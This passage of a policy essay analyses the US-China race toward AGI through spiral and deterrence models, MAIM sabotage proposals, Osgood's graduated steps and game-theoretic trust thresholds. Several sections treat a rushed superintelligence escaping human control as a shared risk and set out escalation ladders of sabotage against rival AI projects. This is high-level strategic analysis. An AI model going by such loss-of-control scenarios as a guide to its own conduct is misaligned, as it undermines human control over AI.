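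Beijing's reading of American motives is the hardest link to document. Angry statements from Chinese ministries would be weak evidence, because a government can denounce a policy as aggressive without fearing it. Better evidence would be Chinese officials telling one another that Washington wants AGI in order to dominate China, or making real sacrifices because they believed it. They could reach that belief without reading much into American statements. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, which set out the goal of global dominance in its first line, appeared during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant there say that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark does not show that anyone in the leadership was frightened, but it fits Glaser's point that a foreign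 policy can strengthen one faction without changing anybody's mind.

Chinese countermeasures are evidence of a spiral only if China would not have taken them anyway. Werner lists restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion state fund for the chip industry, which Beijing announced in May 2024. The restrictions look like retaliation. The fund is weaker evidence, because it was the third round in a decade and the first came before the 2022 controls. Neither is a step towards AGI in particular. Such a step might be a state project that gathered computing power in one place, or new secrecy around Chinese laboratories, soon after an American claim or restriction.

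The loop is complete only if Washington mistakes a Chinese response to American pressure for an unprovoked move. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's senior adviser on AI, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. His reaction shows how quickly an official can treat a company's product as evidence about national policy. It isn't an example of the full mistake, which would require American pressure to have caused the Chinese move.

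Some research suggests that Washington would be prone to that error. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that in American government documents from the Cold War, a stronger sense of American power went with a stronger sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If the same holds for AI, a longer American lead might not make officials in Washington feel less threatened. Deciding by committee may not correct the error either. In a large experiment, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when new information arrived.

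### Why governments miss their own part in a spiral

The loop continues only if at least one government fails to see how it contributes to the other's hostility. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives three explanations for this failure: psychology, nationalism, and a mistaken belief about how states respond to threats.

According to the psychological explanation, leaders think well of their own conduct, blame its harsher side on circumstances, usually the other state's behaviour, and assume that the other state knows all this. When it reacts with hostility, they attribute the reaction to malice. They conclude that it must know it is in the wrong, that it is only testing them, and that it will back down if they stand firm. An American official might reason, for example, that China's military build-up made chip controls necessary, that Beijing knows America means it no harm, and that the Chinese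 protests are therefore insincere.

One check on this reasoning is to swap the countries. If Beijing published a plan for global dominance in AI, few people in Washington would think it was only about market share. Something similar happened in 2017, when a Chinese plan whose stated aim was only to become a world leader in AI set off alarm in the United States. Making decisions in groups does not remove such biases. In three group experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as susceptible as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish policies, including the tendency to see deliberate intent behind another side's acts.

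The nationalist explanation is that states teach a flattering history in school to encourage patriotism and self-sacrifice, so their citizens do not know whom their country has injured and cannot see why anyone would fear it. Werner thinks Chinese leaders would fear another "century of humiliation", the Chinese name for the period from the 1840s to the 1940s when technologically stronger foreign powers defeated China and took territory and privileges from it. Someone who grew up with that history can dread a technological gap without believing every forecast about superintelligence. An American who learned little of it may think a promise of a benign American lead should reassure everyone.

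Nationalism can mislead Chinese leaders in the same way, by hiding how China's conduct looks to its neighbours. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, reanalyses survey data from China and the United States and finds that nationalism consistently predicts support for hawkish policies. In its simulations, a moderate rise in nationalism makes mutual escalation much more likely, but this result depends on the model's assumptions.

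The last explanation is that leaders expect a threatened rival to yield. In international relations, a state "bandwagons" when it joins the stronger side and "balances" when it resists, and Van Evera thinks balancing is more common. Amodei's 2024 plan for an entente of democracies relied on bandwagoning, because he hoped that isolated adversaries would eventually stop competing. Rendall and colleagues see a bolder version of this expectation in Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive attack by China, and could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese regime with acceptable losses.

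Wilhelm II, one of Van Evera's examples of a leader with this belief, also failed to understand that Britain had a vital interest in preventing any single state from dominating Europe. A government that announces a decisive strategic advantage is announcing dominance on a much larger scale, so anyone who expects states to balance should expect a stronger reaction from Beijing than Britain's, if Beijing believes the announcement.

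Leaders may also prefer firmness by instinct. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and shows of resolve, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Their evidence is an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American foreign policy elites in the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They think the instinct helped early humans deter attackers, so they do not conclude that it is mistaken. But their results suggest that firmness can be popular in Washington even if nobody there has worked out how Beijing will respond.

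### Survey experiments in China and the United States

Researchers can seldom experiment on the leaders who make these decisions, but they can test whether ordinary people think in the way that spirals require. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (*World Politics*, 2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States. They examined how prone people are to security dilemma thinking, in which each side acts for defensive reasons and does not realise how the other perceives it. They also tested whether taking the other side's perspective reduces the problem.

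The responses were consistent with the security dilemma, especially among the Chinese respondents. They are some of the best available evidence for the half of the loop that is weakly documented. If Chinese officials resemble these respondents, they will readily see hostility in measures that Washington considers defensive and underestimate how threatening their own reactions look.

The findings on empathy fit poorly with the spiral model's usual advice. Van Evera wants states to study each other's interests and perceptions, in the hope that a government that understands its rival's fear will act more gently. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. They conclude that scholars have overstated the benefits of empathy.

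*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph on how American national security staff understand China, suggests why. American observers tend to be egocentric, meaning that they put themselves in the rival's place but assume the rival thinks as they do. Chinese observers tend to perceive the other side as an adversary from the start. The American bias may be especially harmful with AGI. Someone who believes that AGI is decisive and imagines being in charge in Beijing will conclude that he would race, and therefore that China is racing. Transformer similarly complains that American policymakers and technology leaders have projected their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China.

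The evidence on empathy is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure* reports that taking the other side's perspective reduced people's preference for escalation, although little of the effect came from a better grasp of the security dilemma. The preprint is not yet peer-reviewed, so it deserves less weight than the *World Politics* article, but the disagreement suggests that the effect of empathy may vary with the dispute and how researchers frame it.

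None of these surveys concerned AGI, and their respondents, unlike leaders, had no intelligence briefings and no rival ministries to satisfy. Kertzer addressed part of this problem by analyzing 162 paired treatments from experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The few people who decide China's policy on AI could still be an exception.

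### Who promoted the race story

Beijing may not be able to stop the American half of the loop by behaving well, because that half may not depend only on Chinese behaviour. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, gives a reason to think so. It is a study of how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China, and one of the four summarised its findings for Transformer.

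The examples go back years before the current alarm about AGI. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Wang was then head of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

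The study concedes that some of the people who promote the story believe it and have legitimate concerns. Werner came to a similar view after reading early writings by Altman and Amodei, where she found a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game. Companies also disagree about what winning requires. The chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic wants tighter controls. The study therefore gives good evidence that companies found the race useful for many purposes, and weaker evidence that they created the belief in it.

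Someone who sincerely believes that AGI is decisive can make the mistakes the handout describes, and might stop promoting the claim if someone pointed them out. A company that gains from the claim isn't promoting it by mistake, so it can continue even if China shows restraint. Chinese officials have no reliable way to tell which kind of speaker they are hearing. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies' lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

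### What a race could lead to

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that Washington should avoid provoking a race because the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. The danger of war is closest to Jervis's concerns. Because nobody can measure AI capability well, two governments could each believe they were stronger, or each fear they were about to become weaker. Even an unjustified fear that the other side could strike first and win might make both governments quick to act in a crisis.

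States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would do so soon. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy a rival's AI programme, and both states have nuclear weapons. They would be less doubtful if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and either government might take that risk to avoid facing a rival with a decisive advantage.

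Werner is more alarmed. She thinks that if China took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously and could not catch up, it might try to halt everyone's progress by seizing Taiwan, where a large share of advanced chips are made, or by disrupting the production of those chips. This would happen only if Beijing believed the decisive-advantage claim more firmly than several of Trump's advisers do.

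### If China is not racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh, like Rendall and colleagues, denies that China is visibly racing to superintelligence. Critics can reply that if China has not changed course on AGI, people who apply the spiral model have predicted a spiral without showing one. The prediction has also had time to come true. More than two years have passed since Aschenbrenner's essays, and four since the first chip controls.

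The most direct reply is that the argument is meant as a warning, and nobody could use a warning that they could confirm only after the race had begun. The size of the effect also matters. It is the difference between two probabilities:

P(China races | the claim) − P(China races | no claim)

Suppose the claim raises the chance of a Chinese race from 30 to 40 per cent. If a race then happened, there would be a three in four chance that it would have happened anyway, so the spiral model would usually look mistaken. Yet a ten-point increase could be well worth avoiding if a race might end in war or in AI that nobody controls. Defenders of the deterrence model reason the same way when they say that even a modest chance of China reaching AGI alone is too much to accept.

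Defenders of the spiral model can also point to the chip dispute, in which American controls led to Chinese retaliation. But states often retaliate over trade without starting a spiral, and a dispute over metals and machinery does not show that Beijing has adopted a new aim for AGI.

American claims may have a delayed effect on China. If Chinese leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, such claims will not frighten them much now, but may do so once AI systems make the claims believable. This would explain why China has not reacted so far. It would also make the spiral model harder to test, because leaders who change their minds once AI has begun to do the work of researchers may be responding to the technology, and might have done the same if no American had ever mentioned dominance. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need to see whether Chinese decisions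 followed American statements and restrictions or new AI models, and whether the officials responsible cited American intentions.

Even with these replies, the spiral remains a forecast, because nobody has yet shown that the decisive-advantage claim has changed Chinese policy on AGI. There is good evidence for the American steps in the spiral but little for the Chinese ones. Werner also accepts that public alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed to AI and Washington lagged behind, so her advice depends on facts about China that could change. But if China has watched American companies build ever stronger systems and has still not begun to race, its conduct gives little support to the objectors' own premise that Beijing will pursue AGI whatever Washington does.

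## Proposals that combine threats with restraint

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is greedy or frightened has reason to combine threats with restraint. So does a government whose rival is both, because the greedy and insecure state Glaser describes responds badly to either policy alone. Several writers on AI and China have proposed doing this. They accept that a bid for dominance will alarm Beijing, as the spiral model predicts, but they do not trust goodwill alone to hold Beijing back.

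### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both already pressed Americans to take competition with China over AI seriously. The three call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

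MAIM begins when one state sees another trying to gain sole control of superintelligence. The first state expects to be in danger whether or not the attempt succeeds, because the rival can use the system to dominate the first state, or may lose control of it and threaten everyone. So the first state prepares to sabotage the project before the rival can finish it. The rival knows this, and either gives up the attempt or never makes it.

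The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, becoming harsher if the rival persists. A state might first corrupt a training run in secret, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, then strike them with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. If both states can do this, each has reason to develop AI more slowly and to let the other monitor its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

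The diagnosis in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is close to the spiral model. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They think a state could reasonably regard a rival's pursuit of AI dominance as an act of war. Americans who see their own lead as benign would therefore be making the mistake that starts a spiral.

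MAIM's remedy, however, is a threat. The threat relies on deterrence but not on the deterrence model, because it does not depend on Beijing reading concessions as weakness. MAIM even requires a large American concession. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, so Washington would have to leave its laboratories and data centres somewhat exposed to Chinese sabotage. Aschenbrenner and Amodei instead want laboratories that no foreign state can penetrate.

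What would Beijing have to believe for this to work? Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case in which the United States leads, and gives his own probability for each link:

- China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- Given that belief, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
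- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more. These figures are one researcher's judgements and do not cover whether the arrangement would last.

The first link is awkward for anyone worried about spirals, because it requires Chinese leaders to believe that American superintelligence would be decisive. Critics of the race story want Americans to stop spreading that belief. Delaney includes raising Chinese concern about the risks of racing among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour.

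Beijing must also believe that it will be safe if it complies, because a threat gives a state no reason to stop if it expects an attack anyway. American discussion of sabotage does not always include this assurance. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on options that Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, set out in case China gets ahead on AGI. He lists infiltration, cyberattack and, as a last and most dangerous resort, bombing. TechRadar's account presents these as ways to stop a Chinese lead and includes no matching limit on American projects.

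### Red lines and the limits of sabotage

In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tests MAIM against conditions drawn from the deterrence literature. He finds that its main weakness is the red line, the point at which a state would start its sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because the step from there to a decisive weapon might be very short. A rival could also approach the line gradually and never give its opponent a clear occasion to act. AI systems already do part of this research, and no particular day will mark the change from helping researchers to replacing them.

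MAIM could fail in the way the deterrence model describes. Each step that goes unpunished gives the racing state more reason to expect that the next will too, until it takes a step its rival has decided not to tolerate.

Foreign governments would also struggle to tell when a project had crossed the line. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve it after training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. The proponents hope the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

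Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

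Their example also counts against MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the 2018 American nuclear posture review gives China a reason not to attack American data centres, because it left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect the data centres. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war.

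Sabotage might also fail. A nuclear strike that gets through destroys its target, but a state can recover from sabotage by rebuilding data centres, moving training elsewhere or spreading it over many sites. Abecassis notes that developers can restore the last good copy of a model if a training run is corrupted. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

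The threat of delay may not deter a state that thinks world dominance is at stake. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, point out that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it. If it risks nothing else, racing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. Deterrence therefore requires threatening other targets too, but attacks on those are much more likely to start a war. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that a prize this large leaves each side trying to launch its system first, even if it knows the system is unsafe.

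Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined rival. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A rival would have to divert time and money from research to protect itself. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, adds that stealing a model can serve the same purpose as sabotage, because the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's.

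The replies are good while AI projects remain vulnerable to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the milder steps on the escalation ladder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became highly resistant to both, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks.

### Can MAIM itself cause a spiral?

The RAND critics fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their case that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war.

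Hendrycks and Khoja say that the fears critics raise come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, states would still spy and prepare to attack, but they would have no agreed escalation ladder and no talks about red lines. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they see such threats as self-defence against a bid for total power.

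They are right that the danger does not begin with MAIM. But they also write that a rival that hardens its projects and refuses inspections has given "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". A frightened state would do the same, especially if its opponent had just announced that it was ready to sabotage those projects. In the spiral model, conflict escalates because states treat each other's defences as proof of aggression, and here the next step might be a missile strike.

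Two of the RAND critics have since moved away from threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium", under which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, improve its intelligence about the other, and prepare its society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. Mueller and David Frelinger make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress.

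These proposals return to the older logic of nuclear deterrence, in which each side is safe because it could survive a first strike. They work best if AGI is not decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one state total dominance. If he is wrong, a state that has promised not to attack may have to watch its rival pull ahead. Beijing must believe that the United States would keep its promise even then. His plan also includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for Beijing to check the reassurances he wants Washington to give.

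### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would also slow down, but only if the United States were ahead, using part of its lead for safety work. This approach is attractive because Washington could slow down without Chinese agreement, so it would not have to trust Beijing.

From Beijing, however, this plan looks very much like a bid for dominance. A United States that wanted time for safety would restrict chips, protect its laboratories and try to lengthen its lead, and so would a United States that wanted to dominate China. Chinese analysts can learn about American aims only from conduct that would be less likely under one aim than under the other. In terms of probability,

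odds of dominance after = odds of dominance before × P(conduct | dominance) ÷ P(conduct | safety)

where the odds compare the chance that Washington seeks dominance with the chance that it seeks only safety. For chip controls the fraction is close to 1, so an analyst who suspected Washington before the controls has no reason to suspect it less afterwards.

The two aims would lead to different conduct only later, when the United States either slowed down or pressed on. By then China would be further behind and less able to respond if it had guessed wrong. Even if Amodei's proposal succeeded completely, China would remain second, because the slowdown would never use up more than the American lead. The United States would keep whatever remained of that lead after the safety work.

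Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise of restraint that would still constrain a state once it had a decisive advantage, since other states could no longer punish it for breaking its word. He suggests that Washington build the promise into its AI, so that American systems would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build successors without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a limit, and Beijing would need some way to verify the rule. He also notes that dominating China could have significant drawbacks even for a state that was sure to succeed, which might make a promise of restraint somewhat easier to believe.

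The plan does not seem to have reassured Beijing. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China's government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Beijing would have reasons to voice this suspicion even if it did not feel it. But the suspicion is easy to understand when the same person calls for both a slowdown and a larger American lead.

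The main risk of the plan is therefore the one the spiral model predicts, in which China races because it thinks it is too dangerous to wait and see how the United States uses its lead. The plan could also fail as the deterrence model predicts, if American companies slowed down while China kept getting chips despite the controls, and Beijing concluded that it only had to wait. Amodei tries to prevent this by proposing to tighten the controls first, but that is the part of the plan that most alarms Beijing.

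### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a different mixture of threats and restraint in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. He saw the arms race as a series of steps in which each side responded to the other and both became less safe, and he thought the same process could run in reverse. He compared the two sides to heavy men on opposite ends of a seesaw balanced over an abyss. When one steps outwards, the other must do the same or both will fall. Either man could start the return by taking a step towards the middle that was small enough not to upset the balance before the other could follow.

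Under GRIT, one state publicly announces that it intends to reduce tension. Without waiting for a promise in return, it takes a small step that the other side can verify, on the date it announced, and invites the other side to respond in any way it chooses. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If not, the first state continues with small steps for some time to give its rival a chance to overcome its suspicion, but takes no greater risks. Throughout, the first state keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional force to defend itself, and it resists any attempt to exploit its restraint.

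Many later versions are stricter and continue only if the rival matches each step. The difference matters with a suspicious rival, which may dismiss the first gesture as propaganda and need to see several before it believes them. A greedy rival, however, can collect several concessions in the same period.

The usual example is President Kennedy's speech of June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode the "Kennedy experiment". It is only modest evidence for GRIT, because the American and Soviet governments had been negotiating over tests for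 years, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both, and the larger arms race continued. Other states could also detect atmospheric tests from a distance, which is much harder to do with AI development.

### Graduated steps on AI

An AI version would have to begin with physical things, because the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity it uses are easier to check than a model's abilities. Abecassis wants red lines around chip factories and concentrations of computing power for this reason. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and systems that verify where chips are, although both are still at an early stage.

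Washington might first publish the location and power supply of every American data centre above a certain size, and invite Beijing to do the same. If Beijing did, Washington could open one site to inspectors. It might then set a three-month limit on the chips that any company could use for a single training run, which it would renew only if inspections showed that Chinese companies were observing a similar limit. Since private companies do most of the American work, the government would need the power to enforce the limit before announcing it.

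Some measures that look like natural first steps are hard to reverse. Washington can end a limit on training after three months, but it cannot recall chips it has allowed Nvidia to ship. Disclosure is the safer first step and chip exports are among the riskiest, judged by the handout's test of whether a concession adds to the rival's power.

Defenders of the deterrence model object to the whole approach. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that arms-control methods suit weapons that inspectors can count and limit, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that states develop through industrial competition. It adds that China, which is behind in advanced models and chips, would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. A limit on chips also would not stop either side from finding better algorithms, which could matter a great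 deal when the number of chips is fixed. But the objection applies most strongly to a general slowdown. A small step that ends if China fails to match it gives China little time to exploit it.

The steps work only if Beijing believes that the United States has no large secret project elsewhere and is holding back by choice, not from a lack of resolve. Beijing does not have to trust the United States with a decisive advantage, because the steps begin before anyone has one. The steps risk the kind of failure the deterrence model describes, in which Beijing accepts each one as its due and offers nothing in return.

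The damage from that failure would depend on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the United States leads by six months and pauses for one, while China carries on and closes the gap by a month. If capability doubles every year, the American advantage falls from about 1.4 times to about 1.3. If capability doubles every month, it falls from 64 times to 32. A step that is small by Osgood's standard today could be very large after AI systems have taken over the research. Washington would therefore do better to start early, although Beijing may see less reason to reciprocate while it doubts that much is at stake.

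## What a decisive prize does to the choice between racing and restraint

Under Osgood's method, a state takes the first step before it knows whether its rival will follow. The risk depends on what the state would lose if the rival raced ahead instead, and the claim that AGI gives a decisive advantage makes that loss look enormous. A small game shows how much the size of that loss matters. The United States and China each choose between racing and restraint without knowing the other's choice, and each then receives one of four payoffs.

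| Payoff | What this state does | What its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| R | Restrains | Restrains |
| T | Races | Restrains |
| P | Races | Races |
| S | Restrains | Races |

The letters come from game theory, where they stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff. Suppose that a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability q. Restraint then brings it qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing brings qT + (1 − q)P. If R is larger than T and P is larger than S, restraint is the better choice when

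q ≥ (P − S) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the minimum probability of the rival's restraint that makes restraint a state's best choice. P − S is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival would have held back. The threshold is high when falling behind is much worse than racing needlessly.

In work from 1997 and 2005, the political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the spiral model into a game between states that are unsure of each other's motives. He showed that a rival's arms build-up can reasonably frighten an unbiased state. In his account, the misperceptions in Jervis's 1976 chapter can make a spiral worse, but a spiral can start without them.

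### Ordinary technology, a decisive prize and a shared danger

The payoffs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much either government values these outcomes. Only the comparison between the rows is meaningful.

| | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Decisive prize | 10 | 7 | 2 | −40 | 0.93 |
| Decisive prize with a shared risk of losing control | 10 | 0 | −20 | −40 | 0.67 |

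With an ordinary technology, a state that holds back alone loses some sales and prestige. It can risk restraint if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will hold back too.

The decisive prize changes only S, the payoff for holding back alone, because a state that does so now loses its independence. The state is still a security seeker. It prefers mutual restraint to racing alone by the same three points as before, and it has no wish to dominate anyone. But it will race unless it is at least 93 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back, and the rival has strong reasons to hide its programme.

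The claim also lowers q. If Washington learned that Beijing had come to believe AGI was decisive, it would have to think Chinese restraint less likely, even if nothing else about China had changed. Beijing would reason the same way about Washington. Each government's fear would then give the other a good reason to be afraid, as in Van Evera's tragedies.

In the last row, racing is dangerous for the racer too, because it may lose control of the AI it builds. T and P both fall, and the threshold drops to 0.67. To hold back, a state would then need odds of two to one that its rival would do the same, instead of fourteen to one. It would still race if its rival raced, because it thinks falling under the other side's power would be worse than sharing the danger.

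This improvement depends on both governments seeing the risk. Suppose Beijing worries about losing control of AI and Washington does not. Washington's threshold remains at 0.93. Beijing knows Washington is unlikely to reach it, so Beijing's estimate of the probability of American restraint falls well short of 0.67. Chinese leaders might therefore race even though they sincerely fear AI.

With some payoffs, trust makes no difference. If T is larger than R, a state gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, and if P is larger than S, it also gains by racing against a rival that races. A greedy state has these payoffs, but a decisive prize can give them to a security seeker too, because a government that has faced a dangerous rival for decades may value ending the danger for good more than any truce. It would then race to win the prize as well as to keep its rival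 from winning it, and no inspection or promise by the rival would change that.

If instead R is larger than T and S is larger than P, restraint is best whatever the rival does. This could happen if two competing projects were much more likely than one to end in war or an uncontrolled AI. Someone who expects any rushed superintelligence to escape control would say both states are already in this position.

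Policies can change this choice by raising S or q. Making a state better able to live with a rival's lead raises S, and the proposals by Frelinger and Mueller and by Mazarr to make the United States more resilient can be understood this way. With the shared risk in the table, raising S from −40 to −25 would lower the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33, and raising it above −20 would make restraint the better choice outright. Inspections would raise q and leave the payoffs unchanged.

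### Offence, defence and the point where a race stops

Jervis used the same four outcomes in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to ask when states that want only safety can cooperate. He gave two variables the most weight. The first is whether attacking or defending is easier. If defending is easier, a state that arms a little late can still protect itself, so S is not very low. The second is whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and those neighbours can see early what it is planning, which makes q easier to judge. The security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier and the two kinds of weapon look the same.

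If the claim that AGI is decisive is true, AGI would give offence an extreme advantage, since the other side would have no effective defence. Outsiders also learn little about intentions from a new data centre, because the same chips and often the same models can serve a hospital, a software company or a military cyber unit.

A model of arms races puts a number on Jervis's first variable. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that Kydd's models allow only one round of arming, and lets his own two states arm year after year. In each round both decide whether to build another unit of weapons and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender, so a large m means that defence is easy. The states build up until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, and then they stop. They reach this point at the smallest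 whole number greater than

1 ÷ (m − 1)

If an attacker needs m times the defender's forces to win, the race ends after one unit each when m = 3, three each when m = 1.5, and eleven each when m = 1.1. As m approaches 1, the race gets longer without limit. The claim that a slight lead in AGI would be decisive implies that m is close to 1.

Real arms races can end this way because a fixed head start matters less as arsenals grow. One extra unit is a large advantage at two against one but a small one at twelve against eleven. If leads in AI compound, a head start matters more as capabilities grow, and there may be no level at which both sides can safely stop until improvement slows.

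Fearon also considers a race between a security seeker and a greedy state, in which the security seeker arms more on average. It wants weapons to deter an attack, whereas the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army that it cannot use to gain anything. By this reasoning, a huge Chinese or American programme would be poor evidence of greed.

### Two RAND models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, build the payoffs from more basic quantities. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If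 either country accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

The result depends on one comparison. When one country accelerates alone, its expected gain from the better chance of coming first is

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the gain from accelerating alone exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are each stable once both countries expect it. In this model R − T and P − S add up to c, so the trust threshold is the gain from accelerating alone divided by c.

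Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is 10, no amount of trust is enough. The threshold is 0.8 if the shared cost is 20, and 0.4 if it is 40.

Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so even the country that comes second gains something from AGI, but people who call AGI decisive have a different outcome in mind. If coming second means subjugation, B should be a large negative number, and the algebra still works. Setting B at −100 raises the gain from accelerating alone to 40. The shared cost of 40, which had lowered the threshold to 0.4, now leaves it at 1, so a country would have to be certain that its rival would hold back.

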